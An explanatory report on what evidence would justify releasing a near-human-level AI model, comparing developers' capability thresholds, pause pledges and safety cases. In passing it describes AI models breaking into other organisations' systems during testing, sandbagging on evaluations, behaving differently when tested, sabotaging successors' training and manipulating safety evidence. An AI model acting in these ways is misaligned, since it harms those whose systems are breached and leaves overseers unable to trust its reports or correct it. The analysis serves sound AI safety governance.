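# What evidence would justify releasing a near-human-level AI model

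## What is being decided when a near-human-level model is released

A near-human-level AI model can do most of a skilled professional's tasks, including AI research, about as well as the professional, though its performance varies by task. Its developer, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), must decide who may use it. Releasing a model means giving access to people outside the developer's staff, whether a few partner firms, paying customers or anyone at all. Developers base the decision on evidence including tests of what the model can do, records of how it behaves and the findings of outside reviewers. People disagree about how much evidence is enough, and by some accounts models of this level already exist. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model meaningfully approximates "artificial general intelligence"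 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

### Uneven ability, and why AI research is a special case

"Near human level" describes a model's average performance, which can differ greatly from its performance on particular tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports success rates for the company's own coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task without a person at each step. The agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing the software that serves a finished model to users. Their estimated success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate,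 a caveat that *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) also highlights.

How much harm a model could do depends on its strongest abilities. A model that plans projects badly but finds software flaws better than most specialists is a dangerous hacking tool, regardless of its average performance. Its weakest abilities matter more for predicting how fast AI research will move, because the work as a whole has to wait for whatever people still do. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would run only twice as fast. OpenAI made a similar point in its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), which said that research has many potential bottlenecks, so its overall pace will probably lag behind the figures for agents.

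Most dangerous abilities do harm through how people use them. Ability in AI research can also shorten the time to the model's own successor. This may lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI models build better successors, which do the same in turn. Usage of the term varies. OpenAI defines it broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and in that sense it has plainly begun. A CNN report carried by Scripps News reserves the term for AI that builds and improves its successors without human intervention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a spectrum in an essay quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The spectrum runs from tasks that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its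 successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

Safety evidence takes time to gather, and a model that speeds up the development of its successor leaves less time to gather it. The model may also pass on its faults, since a model that writes training code can put a flaw into the next model, by accident or otherwise, without the engineers noticing.

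All of this can begin before a public release, through internal deployment, which is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary on the European Union's AI law, Pistillo (2026) points out that internal deployment can be permanent or a stage before release, as when OpenAI kept GPT-4 in house for six months before making it public. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European law covers internal use at all. Harm has also occurred before release. According to the dated list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly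 during testing.

### The forms of release, and which of them a developer can undo

Internal deployment gives the developer the most control, because it can monitor its own staff's use and stop it at will. Release to selected partners adds outsiders whom the developer knows by name and can bind by contract. A paid interface opens the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's computers. OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra through both an app and an API in November, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In all three cases, the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, normally stay on machines the developer controls, so it can tighten the filters, close an account or switch the model off.

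Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy, run and retrain the model, and retraining can remove its refusals. Nobody can recall the copies. Evidence in favour of an open-weight release therefore has to hold for every later use and modification, and it cannot depend on safeguards that run on the developer's servers.

Withdrawing a model released in one of the other forms does not fully reverse the release. If someone steals the weights, even the most cautious internal deployment becomes close to an open release. Customers can train a rival model on the answers they collect, a practice known as distillation. If the model has broken into a company's network, withdrawing it does not return what it took. Internal use for AI research is harder to reverse than most kinds of use, because a successor that the model helped to build remains after the model is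 withdrawn.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, from internal use to selected partners to the public, so that it can learn from each step while it can still turn back. This works well when risk grows with the number of users, but for a model that does AI research, some of the gravest risk arises during internal use, the first step.

### Could it, would it, and would safeguards stop it

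*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) gave pre-release testing for catastrophic risk its general form. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research centres. A few such tests already existed. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread on their own, which would involve steps such as earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves. The paper turned trials like these into a procedure in which the developer tests the model throughout training, lets outsiders test it too, and writes a risk assessment, then uses that assessment to decide whether to continue training, whether to deploy and how tightly to guard the weights. The paper defines "extreme" as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions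 of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

Any evidence for release has to answer three questions, and the paper supplies most of the material for them.

*Could the model cause a catastrophe?* This is a question about the model's abilities. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with weapons, long-range planning, self-proliferation and building new AI systems. They listed the last of these three years before OpenAI reported an automated "research intern". They expected the worst cases to combine several abilities, and noted that a user or a hired human can supply one that the model lacks.

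*Would it?* is a question about propensity, or alignment: whether the model pursues goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown, colludes with other AI systems, or gives way to malicious users. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be the harder question to test, because the answer has to hold across situations that testers cannot all foresee. A model's statement that it does not mind being switched off reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

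The decision to release a model depends partly on whether safeguards would prevent harm. Some safeguards guard against misuse by users, such as filters on dangerous requests and limits on who gets access. Others guard against harmful actions by the model itself, such as monitoring what it does, isolating it from the internet, and having a quick way to shut it down. A safeguard that works well against a careless customer may do little against a model that can find software flaws.

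For a catastrophe to happen, the model must have the ability to cause it, a user or the model itself must turn that ability to harm, and the safeguards must fail. Convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability would therefore be enough to rule out catastrophe. Evidence of good behaviour would not be enough, because a well-behaved model can still help a user who deceives it. Shevlane and colleagues accordingly proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm were it misused or misaligned, and deploying such a model only with very strong controls and very strong assurance about its behaviour. They added that even a restricted deployment might be too dangerous if the model were sufficiently capable and badly aligned.

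As models approach human-level ability, developers can rely less on what the models cannot do to justify releasing them. They must rely more on evidence about how the models tend to behave and how well safeguards work, and that evidence is weaker. Shevlane and colleagues called testing necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much trust in it could lead developers to deploy risky models under a false sense of security.

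### Two errors and the burden of proof

A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a safe one. Releasing a dangerous model can cause the extreme harm just described, some of it beyond repair. The harm from withholding a safe one is less visible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and argues that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly made ones. Withholding a model can also hurt the developer commercially. Amodei has said that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song,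 New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches).

Let *p* be the probability, after all the tests, that the model is dangerous in the form proposed for release. Let *H* be the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is not. Releasing the model has an expected harm of *pH*, and withholding it has an expected loss of benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice only when *p* is smaller than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, *p* has to be below about 0.1%. Suppose a developer starts out 5% sure that its model is dangerous, and runs a test that every safe model passes and that catches nine dangerous models in ten. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 0.5%, which is still about five times the threshold.

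The figures are invented, and people who accept the formula can disagree about every input. Withholding a model usually only delays its release, so *B* is the value of some months of use, not of all the use the model will ever get. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, withholding prevents less harm than *H*. The deepest disagreement is over how far care can reduce *p*, and how soon. Amodei holds that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI system far smarter than people.

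If the burden of proof is on the developer, inconclusive evidence means the model stays unreleased until the company has shown that it is safe enough. A failure to find danger counts as evidence of safety only if the search would have found the danger had it existed. Amodei wants compliance with AI law to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Putting the burden on the developer is also practical, because the developer knows the model best, has the fullest access to it and stands to gain from its release.

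Small differences in wording change who bears the burden of proof. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that in September Amodei described checkpoints at which a model past a stated level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. That rule puts the burden on the developer. In November he also asked for the government to have the power to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Read literally, that allows a model to be released unless an official makes the case against it.

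No developer can prove that a system will never do harm, so a burden of proof with no stated standard amounts to a ban. If the developer writes the standard, the burden becomes a formality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries about the second outcome. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he values the risk reports that developers publish but doubts that anyone could specify one that a company would find hard to game. Lifland grants that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so young, but would still rather leave them to a government than to the companies.

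### Autumn 2026

In September OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It added that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue. Its chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Later that month the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed some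 launches because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

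## The capability thresholds developers have set and what each requires

A rule that delays a model's release until there is enough evidence has to specify which models it covers. Developers do this with capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards or more evidence. The research organisation METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies include thresholds for dangerous abilities such as bioweapons work and hacking, tests meant to draw out a model's full ability, security for the model's weights, and conditions for halting deployment or development.

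The companies agree less about where to set the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model could replace the company's researchers or has doubled the pace of progress, while OpenAI's lower threshold depends on how much the model helps each researcher. A model can therefore meet one company's threshold while falling well short of another's.

### Anthropic: replace the researchers or double the pace

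Anthropic has changed its AI-research threshold several times. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that contained these thresholds.

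Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) has no entry-level threshold. A model now meets the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. It could replace every research scientist and engineer at the company at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The second requires overall capabilities to advance at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

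Doubling the pace of progress is a high bar because it means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling one input to research does not necessarily double its output.

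Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace flat. Its reason is that the trend might just continue. Anthropic intends the threshold to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model could therefore do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as progress looked ordinary from outside.

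A separate threshold, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, covers part of that gap. It applies to a model that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that has some capacity to deceive and to pursue goals by itself. Such a model could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

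No fixed set of tests determines whether a model has crossed either threshold. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or signal danger too early. It now says it cannot give specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle the question. This is reasonable because tests go out of date within months, but outsiders can check little except the company's reasoning.

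Anthropic requires less of itself past the research threshold than it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, systematically check its models' behaviour, and find more flaws in its safeguards through in-house attacks than its paid outside bug-hunters do. It also promises to publish risk reports with outside review.

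Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation is closer to a standard of proof. A developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, could use the model or its stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Because AI systems may by then be producing much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to examine whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

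The policy lets Anthropic start using a model internally before publishing any of this. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses risks from research automation or misalignment well beyond those it has discussed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. The policy calls for full risk reports every three to six months.

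The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of its report has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must examine the report. Reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive after the deployment decision.

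### OpenAI: a good assistant, then a fivefold pace

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. One sufficient sign of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

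OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the fivefold pace a lagging one. Waiting for the lagging indicator could be risky, because OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a new generation every four weeks, and about three generations would appear during three months of confirmation. The fivefold figure is also far above Anthropic's doubling. If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold for pace but not OpenAI's. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic measures overall capabilities and OpenAI measures the time between generations. But on Anthropic's illustrative numbers, five years of progress in one year would be a gain of about 59,000 times, compared with 81 times for a doubling of the pace.

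OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a level by running automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. It can follow these with slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or outside evaluation. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then judges the evidence as a whole. OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. If a model might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, testers must either overcome this or assume a cautiously high estimate of its ability.

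OpenAI also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets its legal duties, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The second of that document's three tiers for loss of control fits a near-human-level model more closely than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model in that tier has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

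For High self-improvement, the only specific requirement OpenAI lists is security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the weights. For High hacking ability, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI says it requires less for self-improvement because High is an early milestone, by which it should already have made significant progress on the larger investments it will need at Critical. Under a general rule, OpenAI still cannot release any High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm.

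*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes High capabilities as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capabilities as opening unprecedented ones. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted the same year, pointed out that the company had yet to work out its response to that level. Until it does, nobody can tell what evidence would end the halt.

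OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

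### Google DeepMind: measured pace and automated teams

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has two for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

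When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that deployment is acceptably safe. A governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models at the research levels. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's approach, which allows the analysis to be published after internal use begins.

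| | Anthropic: automated R&D | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: research levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Model could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer | Superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Use has sped up AI progress substantially, or model can automate any AI research team |
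| **Evidence** | Company's reasoned judgement; no tests fixed in advance | Automated tests, expert follow-up, overall judgement | As for High, plus months of observed pace for the lagging sign | Tests that give early warning, and expert assessment |
| **Before internal use** | No published case; analysis within 30 days of finding significantly higher risk | Security controls | Halt development until standards exist | Safety-case review for large-scale use |
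| **Before public release** | Published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Safeguards at a standard not yet written | Safety case that a governance body accepts |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | Same as High | Company governance bodies |

### A model that runs every experiment while people choose the direction

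A model could write the code for every experiment at an AI company, launch the runs, fix what breaks and analyse the results, while people still decide which questions to pursue and which results to build on. On most measures, this model would do the bulk of the research.

A model that could take over all the experimental work would very likely have crossed Anthropic's old threshold, because entry-level researchers mostly carry out experiments that someone else has chosen. It would also be High by OpenAI's definition, because it would help each researcher more than one good engineer could.

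The model does not meet the top thresholds set by Anthropic and OpenAI. As long as people set its direction, even if a handful could do so, it does not replace Anthropic's entire research staff or fully automate research in OpenAI's sense. Choosing a good problem is a large part of a scientist's job, so skill at experiments alone would not make the model a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind's automation level is harder to apply because "any team" is ambiguous. The model falls short if the phrase means every team, but if it means at least one, automating a group that only runs experiments for others might be enough.

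Whether a model can meet the tests for pace depends on how long the human part of the work takes. If people spent a fraction *h* of a project's calendar time choosing directions, and still take as long to choose them, the project can speed up by at most 1/*h*, however fast the model works. Doubling the pace therefore requires *h* to be no more than a half, and a fivefold pace no more than a fifth. If people's choices took 30% of the time, the ceiling would be about 3.3, which is enough for the doubling in Anthropic's test but not for the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. Time spent waiting for scarce computers lowers the ceiling further, because a model cannot make a training run finish sooner just by managing it well.

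The same model could therefore fall above or below Anthropic's threshold, depending on how much computing power the company has. Its opportunities to do damage would hardly change, because it would still write the code that trains the next model and analyse the tests meant to reveal faults in it. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings probably does apply here, given how much staff would rely on the model. Anthropic also says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured research thresholds with lighter requirements. The entry-level threshold it dropped was one of these.

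### What happens when a competitor does less

Anthropic and OpenAI both let rivals' conduct affect their own requirements. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

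OpenAI reasons that a dangerous model elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If people can already get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide it. The argument works best for misuse and is much weaker for misalignment, because a rival's misaligned model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run, and two such models could do more damage than one.

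Critics thought the clause weakened OpenAI's safety commitments. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported their charge that OpenAI was already lowering its standards to deploy faster, and noted that twelve former employees had backed a legal case against the company. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival limits how much it can relax its safeguards. But it ties the minimum to the least careful developer with a comparable model, which gives little assurance if that developer has almost no safeguards.

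In its version, Anthropic makes firm commitments for two situations, both involving models past its automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. If a competitor has adopted a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

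Neither of Anthropic's firm commitments covers a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every rival is careful. Many people would consider this the most likely and most dangerous situation, yet the company promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, and the company must explain how it compared itself with its rivals.

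### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, kept much of that structure. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were ready. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the unconditional commitment.

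The main reason Anthropic gives for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing the exact controls for future models in advance was too rigid. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the change to keep what had worked in more than two years of experience and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

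The problem with the main argument is that every developer can use it. If each company refuses to stop until the others do, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer a pause. A pledge to pause was one way for a company to show that it would accept a disadvantage, which gave its rivals some reason to follow. Outsiders could also easily check whether a company had stopped, whereas it is much harder to judge whether Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead".

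On the other hand, a pledge protects nobody if the company would abandon it under pressure, and it may be better to know that in advance. The new policy also requires more disclosure. At least 200 employees must see each risk report unredacted, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. These measures make a bad decision more visible but don't oblige the company to stop.

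Anthropic delayed some launches in November 2026 though no pledge required it to, so it was still willing to hold models back after dropping the commitment. But OpenAI had recently held back a model too, so the delays don't settle whether a careful company would hold back if that meant losing its position to a rival that kept going.

### OpenAI's rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that the new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as deployment, and take more account of the environments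 in which models operate. Version 2, from April 2025, still appeared to be the latest edition in late November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the definitions of High and Critical self-improvement will change.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the old framework before any of its models became Critical, but the update was not ready on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in hacking. In that situation, version 2 calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI instead paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let work on Astra continue where the computing environment met new security standards. This was arguably within the rules, since the model only might have been Critical, but it shows how much a threshold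 depends on what a company does when it is unsure.

OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its published framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and reviews each model before it advances from research to internal use and then to external release. For self-improvement, these measures go well beyond the security controls that version 2 of the framework specifically lists at High.

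## Safety cases: arguing that a release is acceptably safe

A capability threshold determines when a developer needs more evidence, but not how to conclude from test results that a release is safe enough. Google DeepMind, in its policy, and OpenAI, in its practice since autumn 2026, use safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured argument that rests on evidence and applies only to a stated use in a stated setting.

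According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case differs from a collection of relevant facts or a checklist of good practices because the developer has to explain why the facts are enough to justify release. If a model failed 19 of 20 hacking tests, the developer could report only that result in a system card, but in a safety case it would also have to explain why those tests cover the attacks that matter and why one success is tolerable. Company policies need the same justification. If OpenAI showed that a model fell just short of its High threshold for self-improvement, it would still have to explain why it thinks such models are safe to release.

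### Borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Companies in sectors such as energy and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that this gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the operator to argue that its system is safe. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, a regulator must accept that argument before granting a licence. The method later spread to aerospace, defence and self-driving cars. By 2014, about three-quarters of Britain's military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format.

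Safety cases suit AI because nobody knows which rules would make a model safe. A regulator could require particular tests, but the list would soon go out of date, and developers would have little reason to do more than pass. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods and has to defend them. However, the outcome then depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement, and outsiders may struggle to check a long technical document that the company publishes only in part. There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues note that such evidence is hard to produce, but that most practitioners consider the method effective.

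### How a developer builds one

The developer first sets the scope of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The scope covers how the developer trained the model, its safeguards, who has access, and which changes would require a new case. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools. If the model improves more than that, the case no longer applies.

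The top claim defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer could confirm this by watching the model in use, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. So the developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that evidence can support, such as that the model lacks a dangerous ability. It must argue both that the evidence supports each sub-claim and that the sub-claims together imply the top claim. The evidence may include test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of company procedures. The developer also writes down its assumptions, such as that a filter will keep working against new attacks.

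In some industries, the top claim of a safety case is a comparison, for example that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. The obvious comparison for a near-human-level model is with the researcher whose work it does, but this could mislead because ten thousand copies of the model could be running at once, all with the same faults.

The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and looks for defeaters, facts that override the reasons for believing a claim. Some defeaters contradict a claim outright, as when a reviewer gets the model to do something the developer said it could not. Others show that the evidence does not support the claim. For example, if the model was sandbagging, a low score on a hacking test is not evidence that it cannot hack. A reviewer can also accept every sub-claim but find that together they do not establish the top claim.

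### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen set out four types of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), and Buhl and colleagues adopted them. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model worked against them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm but claims that it reliably will not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers, which are other systems that have examined the model and judged it safe.

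Inability arguments were the best-established type of argument in 2024. Buhl and colleagues thought that developers were arguably already making them implicitly in their system cards. The other types had no well-established methods.

Deference to AI advisers is the hardest argument to start with. The developer has to show that the advisers are competent and honest before relying on them, and at first it can do so only with one of the other arguments. Advisers that share the model's training data or ancestry may also share its faults and so miss them. Some deference may still be hard to avoid, because once models run most of a company's experiments and analyse the results, they produce part of the evidence in its safety cases.

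### A worked case for a model that speeds up AI research

Suppose a developer has a model that runs most of the developer's experiments and has noticeably sped up its research. The developer wants to offer the model to the public through a paid interface while its own staff keep using it. The top claim of the safety case is that these two uses will raise the probability of a catastrophe over the next six months by less than a stated amount. The case needs five sub-claims.

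1. *The developer has identified every serious way in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe.* The evidence is a record of how the developer searched, including what outside specialists in weapons, hacking and AI research added, and a comparison with past incidents. An incident of a kind that nobody had listed would be a defeater.

2. *The model cannot carry on AI research without people choosing its direction and following its work.* This needs results from long research projects, proof that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and a margin for six months of better tools. If staff were approving results they no longer understood, the claim would fail whatever the test scores.

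3. *The model does not pursue goals of its own, either in the developer's research or in customers' work.* Evidence could come from tests of behaviour, training records and logs of internal use. Signs that the model acts differently when it recognises a test would undermine much of it.

4. *Neither customers nor thieves can use the model to cause a catastrophe.* The developer needs results from skilled outsiders who have tried to get past its filters and account checks, and from security staff who have tried to steal the weights. One reliable way round the filters would be enough to defeat this claim.

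5. *Research will not move so fast that the other evidence goes out of date before the developer can renew it.* The developer has to compare the pace of its research with the time it needs for a full round of tests. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, as at OpenAI's Critical pace, and testing took eight weeks, the developer would always be reasoning from tests of a model two generations old.

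The first four claims have to hold at release, and the fifth has to keep them true for six months.

In practice, each sub-claim would need its own supporting claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports four that would fit under the claim about the model's goals: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is to assess these four claims at OpenAI under an agreement from November 2026. The second and third rely on nobody having found subversion, which is weak evidence unless the fourth is also true.

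### What 95% confidence in each claim adds up to

Say that reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Reviewers who find every part of the case convincing should therefore put the chance that it contains a false claim at about 23%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, they would need to be about 99% confident in each part.

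A false claim weakens the argument, but it does not make a catastrophe certain. If one false claim in ten led to a dangerous release, the chance of a dangerous release would be about 2.3%. That is still more than twenty times the 0.1% limit that applies when the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit.

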